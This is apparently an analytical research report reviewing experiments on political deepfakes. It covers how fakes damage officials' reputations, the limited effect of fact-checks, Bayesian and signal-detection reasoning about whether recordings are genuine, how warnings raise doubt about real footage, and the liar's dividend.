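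Participants rated the deepfake the least credible of the four, 0.63 SD below the genuine clip. Yet on a scale from 1 to 7, belief that von der Leyen wanted to favour Christian refugees averaged 4.01 after the deepfake and 4.25 after the cheapfake, against 3.47 after the genuine clip. The deepfake also lowered ratings of her integrity by 0.30 SD, which puts the average rating from its viewers at about the 38th percentile of ratings from those who saw the genuine interview. The cheapfake had a smaller effect on these ratings, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero or from the deepfake's effect. Because the comparison group watched a genuine interview rather than nothing, part of the gap could come from the interview improving her image.

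A fake that viewers find unconvincing on average may still hurt an official because a minority believes it. If one viewer in five believed the fake and rated von der Leyen 1.5 SD lower, the average rating would fall by 0.3 SD even if nobody else changed their mind. Another explanation is that people absorb what they hear without fully accepting it. Weikmann and colleagues note that people form beliefs even from television drama, which they know is fiction, and that a doctored photograph can plant a false memory. Their data fit this second explanation somewhat better, because differences in credibility did not account for the false belief about refugees. Wegmann and colleagues' viewers also learned about as much from the deepfaked lesson as from the original, although they found it less credible.

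A deepfake that few people believe may still make viewers dislike the official it imitates. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* describes a 2024 experiment in which 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands watched deepfakes of a prominent Democrat. Viewers found a realistic fake with plausible content much more credible than fakes with implausible content, but the implausible ones did more damage to the politician.

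The most detailed evidence on this point comes from Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*. In 2021 they surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week. Some participants watched a deepfake and others watched a genuine address. The American fake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who broke into the Capitol, and the Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme speech against immigration (Petrova 2026, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*).

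Viewers in both countries found the fakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, but they still thought worse of Pelosi and Buma afterwards. Opinions fell most among each politician's supporters. Opponents' ratings changed little, mainly because they were already very low. The fakes did not win people over to the views expressed in them. Americans who watched the fake Pelosi did not become more sympathetic to the riot.

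This can be true even though Barari and colleagues found that people are quicker to doubt a scandal that reflects badly on their own party. A supporter may be more inclined to call the clip fake and still feel let down by it, while an opponent already thinks badly of the official.

### Changing a vote

The evidence on voting is weaker because researchers ask people how they would vote instead of observing their actual votes. Dan found that fake videos reduced willingness to vote for the invented politician. Participants lose nothing by abandoning a fictional candidate, so the same fake would probably change fewer votes in a real campaign.

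For *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), Murphy, Ching and colleagues asked a first-year undergraduate in Ireland to make the most convincing deepfakes of real politicians he could with tools available online, then showed the results to 443 people. According to Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, a fake made with a paid service lowered participants' desire to vote for Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister, by 23 percent, and an audio-only fake lowered it by 31 percent. Fakes of the opposition leader Mary Lou McDonald had no effect on voting intentions. The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers divided participants into small groups across two stories and several formats. The difference between the results for Harris and McDonald still suggests that findings about one politician or one invented story may not apply to others.

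Some participants also remembered events that had never happened. Of those who read the false story as text, 6 percent said they remembered the event, compared with 14 percent for audio or video and 25 percent for the paid version. Realism thus affected memory even when it did not reliably change votes.

Amacher and colleagues asked people's opinions on the ballot measure before and after the video, and found that AI speakers changed them about as much as real speakers did. They conclude that deepfakes influence voters as effectively as genuine media. However, with about 316 people per type of video, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. It also tested persuasion by a stranger on a subject chosen to arouse little emotion, not whether a deepfake can turn voters against a politician they know.

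Evidence from real elections is no clearer. After the Slovak party leader Michal Šimečka lost the 2023 election despite leading in the polls, commentators speculated that a fake audio recording of him had decided it. But nobody can know how the vote would have gone without the recording, and a party can fall short of its poll numbers for many reasons. The experiments do not rule out a decisive effect in a close race, but they make one hard to assume, because the effects they found are modest, vary between politicians and were mostly measured minutes after people saw the fake.

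### What a fact-check repairs

Dan also showed some participants a journalistic fact-check, which greatly reduced the damage to the invented politician and in some cases removed it. Hameleers and colleagues followed the fake immediately with a point-by-point fact-check of its statements. This made viewers even less likely to believe the video, but their opinion of Pelosi or Buma did not recover.

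The difference probably comes from how the fakes did their harm. Viewers of Dan's fakes knew nothing else about the politician, so the scandal gave them a reason to dislike him and its refutation took that reason away. Most viewers of the Pelosi and Buma fakes doubted them from the start, and a fact-check could undo little of the harm if the harm did not depend on belief. The harm that remained also counts against the idea that a few believers caused all of it, since fewer believers should then have meant less harm.

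The wording of the correction may matter too. A point-by-point rebuttal of an extreme speech repeats the speech alongside the politician's name. This is a guess, because neither experiment compared different kinds of fact-check. In both experiments, every participant assigned to receive the correction got it. Outside an experiment, many people who see a fake never see the fact-check, and others see it days later.

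### How long the damage lasts

Hameleers and colleagues surveyed participants on the first day, two days later and three days after that. By the last survey, negative feelings towards Pelosi and Buma had largely faded in both countries, even though the fact-check had not removed them. The results show that one clip need not do lasting harm, but they leave open what happens when fakes keep appearing during a campaign.

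Repetition is the main reason for caution. Americans who watched the Pelosi fake twice thought even worse of her, but did not find it more believable. However, according to NTU Singapore's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims*, an international study led by Saifuddin Ahmed found that people who had seen the same deepfake repeatedly were more likely to believe it, especially if they got their news mainly from social media. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, in which a familiar claim feels more likely to be true. The Pelosi fake may have been too far out of character for familiarity to make it more believable. The invented British rules about heating and flights are more ordinary, and people whose feeds repeatedly show them the same template are most likely to be affected.

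A short-lived effect can still matter if it comes at the right moment. In the experiment with Pelosi and Buma, opinions recovered within a week, but the fake Biden call went out two days before the New Hampshire primary.

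## When it is reasonable to doubt a genuine recording

Because viewers now miss many fakes, they have good reason to be less sure of recordings that look genuine. Someone who doubts a genuine video of a minister may be reasoning well, since a good fake could have looked the same. Doubt can still be excessive, and how much is reasonable depends mainly on how common fakes of that kind are and what checks the recording has passed.

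### How the share of fakes changes the odds

In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) use Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability given new evidence, to work out how far a voter should trust a political recording. The figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 recordings of politicians are fake, and a detector catches 80 percent of fakes but wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine recordings. It flags 400 fakes and 475 genuine recordings. Of the 9,125 recordings it does not flag, 100 are fake and 9,025, or 98.9 percent, are genuine.

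If half of the 10,000 recordings were fake, 1,000 fakes and 4,750 genuine recordings would pass. An unflagged recording would then have only an 82.6 percent chance of being genuine. The detector is just as good as before, so the difference is entirely due to how common fakes are.

A flag can also be weaker evidence than it seems. When 5 percent of recordings are fake, 475 of the 875 recordings the detector flags are genuine, so a politician who cited a flag as proof of forgery would be wrong 54 percent of the time.

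### When a missing signature counts against a recording

Some cameras and editing programs attach a digital signature that lets anyone check where a file came from. Suppose 90 percent of genuine recordings carry a signature that forgers cannot copy. In the example with 500 fakes, that leaves 950 genuine recordings unsigned, and the detector passes about 902 of them. It still passes 100 fakes, all unsigned. An unsigned recording that passes the detector therefore has only about a 90 percent chance of being genuine.

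The general formula in Darapaneni and colleagues' model, with p for the share of recordings that are fake, is:

Pr(genuine, if unsigned and unflagged) = (1 − p)(1 − c)(1 − f) / [(1 − p)(1 − c)(1 − f) + p(1 − s)]

Here c is the share of genuine recordings that carry a signature, f is the share of genuine recordings the detector wrongly flags, and s is the share of fakes it catches. The example gives (0.95 × 0.1 × 0.95) / (0.95 × 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2), which is 0.09025 / 0.10025, or about 0.90. With no signatures, c is zero and the formula gives the earlier results.

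Signatures remove doubt about signed recordings and concentrate it on unsigned ones, without changing the number of fakes. In this example, an unsigned recording that has passed the detector is less credible than a recording that nobody has checked, which has a 95 percent chance of being genuine. Darapaneni and colleagues see this as the intended effect of signing, because it gives campaigns a reason to sign whatever they want people to believe.

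The same effect would be unfair to a witness whose phone doesn't sign its videos, unless viewers set c to the share of genuine recordings of that kind that carry a signature when they reach the viewer. If a ministry signs 99 percent of its videos, an unsigned one that passes the detector has only a 47 percent probability of being genuine. If nobody signs phone footage of street protests, the probability for such a clip is still 98.9 percent. WhatsApp removes signatures by default, so a missing signature on a clip forwarded there means very little.

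Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, reaches a similar conclusion for the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and other serious offences. Dashti argues that judges should normally treat a missing credential as neutral, unless one should have existed or there is evidence that someone removed it. In 2017 the court issued an arrest warrant that relied on social media videos of executions in Libya, and nobody should expect footage from that time to carry a credential.

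Under Dashti's proposal, a party objecting to a recording would need to give the judges a concrete reason to examine it more closely, such as inconsistent metadata, several conflicting versions of the file, or a source that has spread manipulated material before. The party would not have to prove that the recording was fake, but saying only that "videos can be deepfaked" would not be enough.

Bayes' rule supports this distinction. The prior probability p already accounts for the existence of deepfakes, which applies equally to every recording, so citing it again as evidence against a particular video counts it twice. Conflicting versions of a recording do change the odds, provided they are more common among fakes than among genuine recordings. The requirement to name a specific fault still has to allow for unequal access, as Dashti recognises, because a defendant who cannot see the original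 file may be unable to meet it.

### Which fakes matter

The calculation is reliable only if the value of p is, and the share of fakes among all videos online is the wrong figure to use. In 2019 the security firm Deeptrace counted about 15,000 deepfakes, of which 96 percent were pornographic. These figures give almost no reason to doubt a recording of a budget speech.

The philosopher Don Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes weaken video as evidence by reducing the amount of information it carries. A video of a politician taking a bribe is strong evidence because such a video would rarely exist without a bribe, and deepfakes make it more likely that such a video exists when there was no bribe. Fallis compares deepfakes to harmless king snakes, which look like venomous coral snakes. Where king snakes are common, the coral snake's pattern is a less reliable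 sign of venom.

Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, argues that the damage fakes do depends on how likely convincing fakes of the relevant kind are to appear, and so on people's motives as well as their tools. For example, anyone can fake a politician uttering a platitude, but hardly anyone has a reason to, while many people have a reason to fake the same politician using a slur. Counting only fakes that already exist seems too narrow, since a viewer could have been fooled by one that someone was about to release. Counting every fake that someone *could* make seems too broad, because people have always been able to lie and others still learn from what they say.

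The 5 percent and 50 percent in the example could therefore describe two kinds of recording from the same week of the same campaign. The more a recording would damage a politician, the more reason there is to check it, but damaging recordings are also the ones the public most needs to be able to believe.

*Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* (Matthews, 2023) examines a theory that a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been wrong, however small the probability of error. For example, someone who holds a lottery ticket can be almost certain that it will lose without knowing that it will. On this view, a viewer might not know that a minister made a remark even when the video is 98.9 percent likely to be genuine. But it can still be reasonable to believe the video and act on it, since voters seldom have anything better than a high probability.

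In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) reply to Fallis that deepfakes may well lead people to accept more false videos, but that the overall threat to knowledge remains negligible. The example supports their view when fakes are rare, because an unflagged recording then loses only about one percentage point of credibility, but it supports Fallis's view when half the relevant recordings are fake.

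### Discernment and general suspicion

A warning about deepfakes can make people better at telling fake clips from genuine ones, or it can simply make them more suspicious of all clips. Suppose that, in a hypothetical test, viewers call 60 percent of fakes and 20 percent of genuine clips fake before a warning. Afterwards, they call 75 percent of fakes and 35 percent of genuine clips fake.

After the warning, viewers catch more fakes but also wrongly reject more genuine clips, so the warning can seem to have worked if researchers report only how many fakes people caught. In a test with equal numbers of fake and genuine clips, accuracy is 70 percent both before and after the warning. If 95 percent of the clips are genuine, accuracy falls from 79 percent to 65.5 percent. Out of 2,000 such clips, viewers catch 15 more fakes and wrongly reject 285 more genuine clips, or 19 more false alarms for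 each extra fake caught.

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate discernment from general suspicion. The theory assumes that each clip gives the viewer an impression of how fake it is. Fakes seem more fake on average, but the impressions from fake and genuine clips form two overlapping bell curves. D-prime (d′) measures discernment as the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. A viewer who cannot tell fake clips from genuine ones has a d′ of zero.

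The response criterion is the strength of impression at which the viewer starts to answer "fake". Lowering it catches more fakes and also produces more false alarms, even if discernment stays the same. If H is the share of fakes called fake and F is the share of genuine clips called fake, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A positive criterion means the viewer leans towards "genuine", and a negative one towards "fake".

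| Imaginary example | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes called fake | 60% | 75% |
| Genuine clips called fake | 20% | 35% |
| Accuracy, half of clips genuine | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy, 95% of clips genuine | 79% | 65.5% |
| d′ (discernment) | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| Criterion | +0.29 | −0.14 |

The warning barely changes how well these viewers tell genuine recordings from fakes, but it shifts them from leaning towards "genuine" to leaning towards "fake".

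Results from *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) show why both figures are necessary. Viewers caught 68 percent of the fakes in one category of videos and 80 percent in another, but they also called 10 percent of the genuine clips fake in the first category and 28 percent in the second. By the formula above, d′ was about 1.8 in the first category and 1.4 in the second, so viewers were better at telling fake from genuine in the category where they caught fewer fakes.

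Comparing studies requires checking how each one defines a false alarm, because researchers often treat "true" as the answer to detect. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, for example, the term means judging a false statement true, the opposite of its meaning in this report.

A lower criterion can be reasonable. If 95 percent of clips are genuine, a viewer who believes every clip will be right 95 percent of the time but will never catch a fake. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor goal, and the best criterion depends on how common fakes are and how much harm each kind of error does. In the imaginary example, the extra suspicion is worthwhile only if missing a fake is more than 19 times as harmful as rejecting a genuine clip. That could easily be true for a diplomat whose supposed foreign minister asks for a login code, since calling back takes a minute. The extra suspicion is much harder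 to justify for a voter deciding whether to believe a video of a minister's speech.

People usually trust by default. According to *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults*, making participants suspicious of a speaker has improved their ability to recognise false messages but made them worse at recognising true ones. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* points out that the right remedy depends on which mistake is more common. Teaching scepticism helps people who believe too many false messages, but people who already reject too many true ones need reasons to trust reliable sources.

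### What recordings do for testimony

Recordings also affect how far people can believe one another. Most people learn about public events from testimony, meaning what others tell them. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020) argues that recordings help keep testimony honest. They can expose a lie directly. In 1974 Richard Nixon had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's Watergate inquiry. He had denied for months that he knew about the cover-up, and he resigned within weeks.

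Rini thinks recordings matter even more when nobody plays them, because people who might have been recorded have a reason to tell the truth. After Donald Trump dismissed FBI director James Comey in 2017, he hinted that he might have tapes of their conversations. When he later admitted he had made none, many observers found Comey more credible. Comey knew that Nixon had recorded his own office, so he had a strong reason not to lie about what was said there.

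Rini most fears that the liar's dividend will remove the pressure that the risk of being recorded puts on people, since they have little to worry about from a tape they can plausibly call a deepfake. A recording would then be only as reliable as the person who supplied it, and could no longer settle a dispute between two people's accounts.

People have known for decades that photographs can be altered, yet testimony has survived. Rini argues that this is because video has been available to check photographs. When a 2019 photo seemed to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger, a journalist looked for video of the event to see what had happened. Rini adds that software can quickly produce fakes in response to a challenge. In 2016 Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter and said no camera had caught it. Reporters then found two videos from different angles, which were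 convincing partly because nobody could have forged both so quickly.

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, disputes that people ever relied on the image alone. In this view, they relied on a practice of taking, editing and publishing pictures, with rules against cheating. Alarm about forged pictures is also old. In 1869, after the trial of a photographer who sold pictures of "spirits", the *New York World* asked who could trust a photograph any longer. Two years later, the photographer Eugène Appert posed actors as members of the defeated Paris Commune, replaced their heads with those of real people and sold the results as pictures of the Commune's crimes. In the following decades, newspapers routinely retouched photographs. Press photographs became trustworthy largely because journalists came to treat faking as a professional disgrace.

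Habgood-Coote concludes that deepfakes make video somewhat less reliable without changing what kind of evidence it is. Harris similarly argues that people can still learn from video if they get it through channels they have reason to trust, although they will miss true information that appears elsewhere. Habgood-Coote notes that Rini would take such advice to mean that video has already become a form of testimony, because viewers have to ask who vouches for it.

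The Nixon tape supports Habgood-Coote because its credibility depended largely on its origin. It came from the president's own recording system, so Nixon would struggle to call it a forgery even today. But in 2018 a Japanese reporter accused the finance ministry official Junichi Fukuda of sexual harassment and released a recording from her own phone. Fukuda said he could not tell whether the voice was his, but the public did not believe him and he soon resigned. An official in his position could now say that someone had cloned his voice, and listeners would have to weigh his word against the reporter's.

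Rini's worry is therefore most serious for recordings by people without a trusted institution behind them, such as bystanders who film police violence. Their footage is also among the least likely to carry a digital signature.

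## How warnings and exposure make people doubt genuine recordings

The third claim in the argument is that deepfakes make people doubt genuine recordings. People might become more doubtful after seeing a fake, learning that a recording they watched was fake, or hearing that fakes exist. In daily life, one person may have all three experiences within a few days, but experiments can separate them. The experimental evidence is best for the effect of hearing about fakes.

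### Seeing a fake

Seeing a fake can make people doubt other recordings only if they suspect something is wrong. Someone who is completely fooled thinks the fake was genuine, so it gives them no reason to doubt the next recording.

Chadwick (2020), in *New article*, described an early experiment on this kind of suspicion that he ran with Cristian Vaccari on 2,005 British adults. They used a well-known 2018 BuzzFeed video in which Barack Obama appears to crudely insult Donald Trump. Partway through, the screen splits to show the comedian Jordan Peele speaking the words. One group saw only the four seconds with the insult. Another saw the first 26 seconds, in which the fake Obama also says that enemies can make anyone appear to say anything. The rest saw the full 70-second video, including the reveal.

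The researchers then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump by that name. Between 15 and 17 percent of each group said yes, so hiding the reveal did not deceive more people, but it did leave more of them unsure. After the four-second clip, 35.1 percent answered "I don't know", as did 36.9 percent after the 26-second clip, compared with 27.5 percent after the full video. Some of these people may only have meant that nobody knows what Obama says in private, but that caution should have been equally common in all three groups.

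Participants also rated their trust in political news on social media on a four-point scale. Watching a version without the reveal raised the share of "don't know" answers by 8.5 percentage points. People who gave that answer trusted such news 0.175 points less than other participants who had started with similar trust. Multiplying the two figures gives a loss in trust of about 0.015 points through uncertainty. This is distinguishable from zero but tiny, and the clips' remaining effect on trust was also close to zero. The evidence that uncertainty lowers trust is weaker than the evidence that the clips raise uncertainty, because the researchers assigned the clips at random but participants became unsure on their own, and those who did may have differed in other ways.

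Every group in the experiment saw a deepfake, so the full video may have reduced uncertainty rather than the shorter clips having created it. Nobody judged a genuine recording either, so the results show that a fake can leave people unsure about a claim made in that fake, but not that the doubt spreads to other videos. Chadwick advised readers to ignore the Washington Post's headline on a summary of the study because it somewhat misrepresented the results.

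Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Believing*, tested how watching AI-generated videos affects people's judgements of genuine ones. One group of participants watched realistic videos from recent AI generators and another watched human-made videos, and then both groups watched human-made videos. The group that had watched AI videos first reported more doubt about whether the later videos were authentic and less confidence in its own judgements.

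The doubt arose even though the researchers clearly disclosed which videos were artificial, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing fakes from the effect of knowing about them. It had only 100 participants. If the groups were equal in size, chance alone could move the difference between them by about 0.4 standard deviations in either direction, so the study could reliably detect only fairly large effects. It also tested short videos of the kind common on social media, not statements by officials.

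*How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) reports an eye-tracking study of 40 people. Where they looked depended less on whether a video was genuine than on whether they thought it was. The paper concludes that mere awareness of AI generation may turn passive viewing into an active search for anomalies. Someone who searches compressed phone footage this way will probably find a blurred hand or an odd shadow, even if the footage is genuine.

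### Learning that it was a fake

Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2024), in *After Deception*, studied what happens when people learn that a deepfake has fooled them. They gave 951 people in Germany either genuine or fake material, as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video, and measured their attitudes before and after revealing the deception. Once participants knew that their material was fake, they considered audio-visual media less credible. The drop occurred in all three formats. Participants who had received genuine material did not change their ratings, which suggests that the drop did not come simply from asking the same questions twice.

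The experiment also measured how confident people were that they could tell real media from fake. Even those who had received genuine material lost confidence, probably because the experiment's questions and explanation reminded everyone how good fakes can be. Viewers often miss recent fakes, so lower confidence may be more accurate. It matters how people respond to their doubt, since an unsure viewer can look for a reliable source or give up on the question.

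Participants rated the credibility of media in general, so the results do not show how many genuine clips they would have rejected. The timing may also have exaggerated the effect on trust, because participants had just learned that the researchers had tricked them and had good reason to be wary of the next questions.

### Hearing about fakes

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested the claim most directly. In two online experiments in 2020, Americans watched a short political video with or without a warning above it. The warning said that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes and that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said. It did not say that the video below was fake.

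In the first experiment, 1,396 participants watched an actor playing an invented politician who promised to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the original recording and half saw a face-swapped version, made by training software on a second video of the same actor. At the end, participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the video was a deepfake.

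The warning raised this rating by 0.5 points (about 0.3 SD) for the deepfake and by 0.73 points (about 0.5 SD) for the genuine recording. The difference between the two increases is small enough to be chance. But if the warning had improved detection, suspicion should have risen more for the deepfake, and there was no sign of that.

Of those who saw the genuine video without a warning, 4.9 percent left before the end, compared with 1.8 percent of everyone else. Because people who leave may differ from people who stay, Ternovski and colleagues calculated their margins of error from the worst case that the missing answers allowed, and the effect remained.

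The second experiment used a real politician, because an invented one with an absurd policy is an unusual test. The clip came from a 2002 debate in which Mitt Romney, then a candidate for governor of Massachusetts, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. All 1,925 participants knew that Romney was a Republican, which made the genuine statement surprising. This time the warning raised the rating by 0.26 points, or about 0.2 SD.

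| "This video is a deepfake" | Deepfake of the actor, no warning | Deepfake of the actor, warning | Genuine Romney clip, no warning | Genuine Romney clip, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreed | 43.7% | 25.7% | 29.9% | 24.8% |
| Neither agreed nor disagreed | 32.1% | 38.9% | 45.9% | 40.6% |
| Agreed | 24.2% | 35.4% | 24.2% | 34.6% |

With a warning, people called the genuine Romney clip a deepfake almost as often as they did the actual deepfake. The two columns come from different experiments with different clips, so the comparison is rough. Still, such a warning could cause many false alarms where most recordings are genuine. Suppose 100 of 2,000 recordings are fake. If the share that people call deepfakes rose by 11.2 percentage points among the fakes and 10.4 points among the genuine recordings, people would detect about 11 more fakes but raise about 198 more false alarms, or about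 18 for each extra fake detected.

The warning also led some people to miss a true fact about Romney's record. Participants who had seen it were 14.1 percentage points less likely to say he had ever supported women's access to abortion. When participants instead listed three facts about him in their own words, those who had seen the warning were 3.1 points less likely to describe him as supporting abortion rights.

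The position of the warning may explain part of the effect, because people who read about deepfakes directly above a video may assume that the video is suspect. Ternovski and colleagues acknowledge that most people hear about deepfakes from the news, long before they watch a particular recording. They also caution that their result applies to alarmist warnings, and that other ways of informing people may not have the same effect.

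Both genuine clips contained statements that viewers had reason to find odd. An ordinary speech would probably lose less credibility, but a recording that exposes an official's wrongdoing is usually surprising too, so viewers may also doubt it.

### Do other warnings have the same effect?

General warnings do not always make people more suspicious. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* describes three experiments in which participants watched a deepfake of someone apparently admitting guilt. A general warning that deepfakes exist did not make them more likely to think the video was fake, but a specific warning that it was a deepfake did. These experiments measured whether people believed deepfakes, so they do not directly contradict the results for genuine clips.

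Yet the general warning made participants less convinced that the person in the video was guilty. They may have given the evidence less weight without deciding it was fake. If people treat genuine confessions the same way, researchers who ask only whether a video is fake will miss some of the damage.

A speaker's credibility may not offer much protection against doubt. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, a warning made people see a deepfake video as less reliable, and the drop was larger when the alleged witness seemed highly credible. That doubt was justified because the video was fake. A similar warning on a genuine video might also reduce the benefit of an official's good reputation, but the experiment did not test this.

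The form of the advice may also matter. In the experiment with fakes of Nancy Pelosi and the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma, some participants first read tips on how to question news sources and spot fabricated stories. The tips had almost no effect, according to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*.

Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, separated the warning from the material that people judged. In November 2023 they showed some of their 897 Canadian participants a two-minute video on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce fake news, using a made-up story about Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. Another group learned how the same tools can make art, with a poem as the example. A comparison group saw no video. Everyone then judged eight news items, each a headline with a picture. Four were genuine and four were AI-generated.

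Participants could barely tell genuine items from false ones. Their discernment (d′) was 0.12 without a video and 0.14 after the video on disinformation. But the disinformation video raised the odds of a "fake" verdict by 16 percent, about equally for genuine and false items. Someone who would otherwise reject half of the items would reject about 54 percent after watching it. After the video on art, the odds were 11 percent higher than without a video, but that increase could be due to chance.

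This is weaker evidence than the Romney experiment. The response criterion shifted towards "fake", from −0.07 without a video to −0.22 after the disinformation video, but this shift could also have been due to chance. The rise in "fake" verdicts was statistically significant only when the researchers counted each of about 7,200 ratings separately, which overstates certainty if one person's eight answers tend to be similar. Participants' comments fit the ratings. After the disinformation video, most said that it had scared them and that they did not know "what to believe anymore".

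### Warnings about false news in general

Research on written news is more extensive, and it suggests that people already tend to be sceptical. The meta-analysis *Spotting false news and doubting true news* combines experiments with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. People rated true news as much more accurate than false news, but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations. A warning that makes everyone more sceptical therefore adds to the more common mistake, which is doubting true news.

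Tulin and colleagues draw on a larger project that measured this side effect among about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong in 2022. Each participant saw two imitation Facebook posts containing fact-checks, tips for spotting false news, news coverage of misinformation or, in the comparison group, unrelated content. Participants then rated the accuracy of true and false claims on a four-point scale.

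In the United States, ordinary coverage of the misinformation problem lowered belief in false claims by 0.14 points and belief in true claims by 0.125 points (about 0.18 standard deviations). In Poland, such coverage made people worse at telling true claims from false ones. In Hong Kong, none of the posts had a clear effect, perhaps because participants there were younger or political opinions there are more settled.

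The researchers also tried to write better versions. In one, they wrote that misinformation is less widespread than people often suggest. In the United States, this version reduced belief in false claims more than ordinary coverage did, but it reduced belief in true claims just as much. Only fact-checks improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones, and only in the United States. Fact-checks may have done better than general warnings because they concern a particular claim.

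Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, found that calmer coverage made people feel less threatened by disinformation. They gave some of 1,790 Americans an alarmist article and others a balanced article, which cited the same studies but added evidence that false news reaches few people and has limited influence. A comparison group that read nothing rated the problem at 5.6 out of 7. The alarmist article raised this rating by 0.17 points, and the balanced one lowered it by 0.81.

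The alarmist article also slightly lowered satisfaction with American democracy, by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale, and increased support for restricting speech online by the same amount. Both effects only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The balanced article had neither effect. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did not ask participants to judge true stories, so balanced coverage may reduce fear without restoring belief in true stories. That would fit the three-country project's results.

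### From one session to years of headlines

The evidence is stronger for warnings than for exposure. Ternovski and colleagues randomly assigned people to receive a warning, showed them genuine recordings, and found that the warning led people to mistake recordings of two different speakers for fakes. Research on written news found a similar side effect using other methods. Only one experiment tested the effect of learning that one has been fooled, and it measured trust in media as a whole. There is no good evidence that seeing fakes without learning that they are fake affects trust in genuine recordings.

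Hearing about deepfakes is probably also more common than seeing them. In March 2021, Ternovski and colleagues searched for "deepfake" on the five most popular American news sites and found 11,700 articles, of which 62.5 percent used words such as "threat", "danger" or "worried". These numbers are rough because the search returned many irrelevant articles. In the British experiment with the Obama video, only 4.1 percent of participants had seen the video before, though it had millions of views online.

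Years of such headlines may not have produced a large increase in doubt. In the American part of the three-country project, the researchers surveyed participants again after a week, and every effect had disappeared, including the lower belief in true claims. If the effects of deepfake warnings fade as quickly, people who hear one only now and then will be unaffected most of the time.

How much doubt builds up depends mainly on how fast the effect of each warning or exposure fades. Suppose a person hears one warning a week and each adds 0.2 SD of suspicion. If the effect is gone after a week, suspicion never exceeds 0.2 SD. If half remains after each week, suspicion levels off at 0.4 SD. If the effect never faded, the total after a year would be 10.4 SD, which is impossible, so people must get used to the warnings, forget them or reach a limit. A single experimental session can measure the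 effect of one warning but cannot show which of these happens.

Researchers disagree about whether doubt grows with repeated warnings and exposure. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think the effects of alarmist coverage probably accumulate, because people hear it repeatedly from many sources, but they did not test this. Ternovski and colleagues say that heavier coverage could increase scepticism, but that people who see more deepfakes might react less strongly. They found some evidence that participants surveyed before the 2020 presidential election distrusted political videos more than those surveyed afterwards. Suspicion may therefore rise when politics is tense and fall afterwards, but the samples were too small to be sure.

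Even without a warning, 24.2 percent of participants thought the genuine Romney clip was a deepfake. Part of that figure may reflect years of headlines about deepfakes, but part must come from the survey itself, which raised the possibility of a deepfake and used a surprising clip. When researchers had earlier shown people genuine videos of Joe Biden and Donald Trump without mentioning fakes, only 6 percent aroused suspicion.

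People also mistake genuine recordings for deepfakes outside experiments. In 2021, police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of high school cheerleaders vaping. Forensic experts found no evidence of manipulation, and the officer who arrested her said he had relied on his "naked eye". It is unclear from this case alone whether reading about deepfakes contributed to his mistake.

A better test would randomly assign people to receive ordinary news reports about deepfakes for several months and have them judge genuine recordings at intervals, with no on-screen warning. Repeating the Romney experiment every year with new participants would be cheaper and would show whether false alarms are becoming more common. But it could not show why, because convincing fakes have become more common over the same years, and some of the additional doubt would be reasonable.

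## The liar's dividend: calling a genuine recording fake

The fourth claim in the argument is that people embarrassed by genuine recordings exploit doubt about such recordings by calling true evidence fake, and that they gain from it. Many politicians have tried this. In experiments, the tactic worked fairly reliably against written reports but much less reliably against video, and there is little evidence that it benefits politicians outside experiments.

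### What counts as a liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by calling true, damaging information fake. Liberty Nation's *Deepfake defense blaming artificial intelligence* quotes the deepfake researcher Hany Farid on the appeal of this tactic: once anything can be fake, "nothing has to be real".

A politician who calls a video a deepfake contradicts the evidence and also explains why it exists, while a plain denial such as "I never said that" offers no explanation. Politicians denied true stories long before AI, so deepfakes are to blame only for any advantage that a claim of fakery has over a plain denial.

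When a speaker calls a genuine recording fake, honest error is hard to rule out because outsiders cannot see what the speaker knew. In September 2025 a video showed someone throwing objects out of an upper window of the White House. President Trump told reporters that it was probably made with AI, although his press team had appeared to confirm hours earlier that it was genuine. Perhaps nobody had told him, but he also remarked that if something really bad happened he might have to blame AI, so he understood the tactic of dismissing real events as fake.

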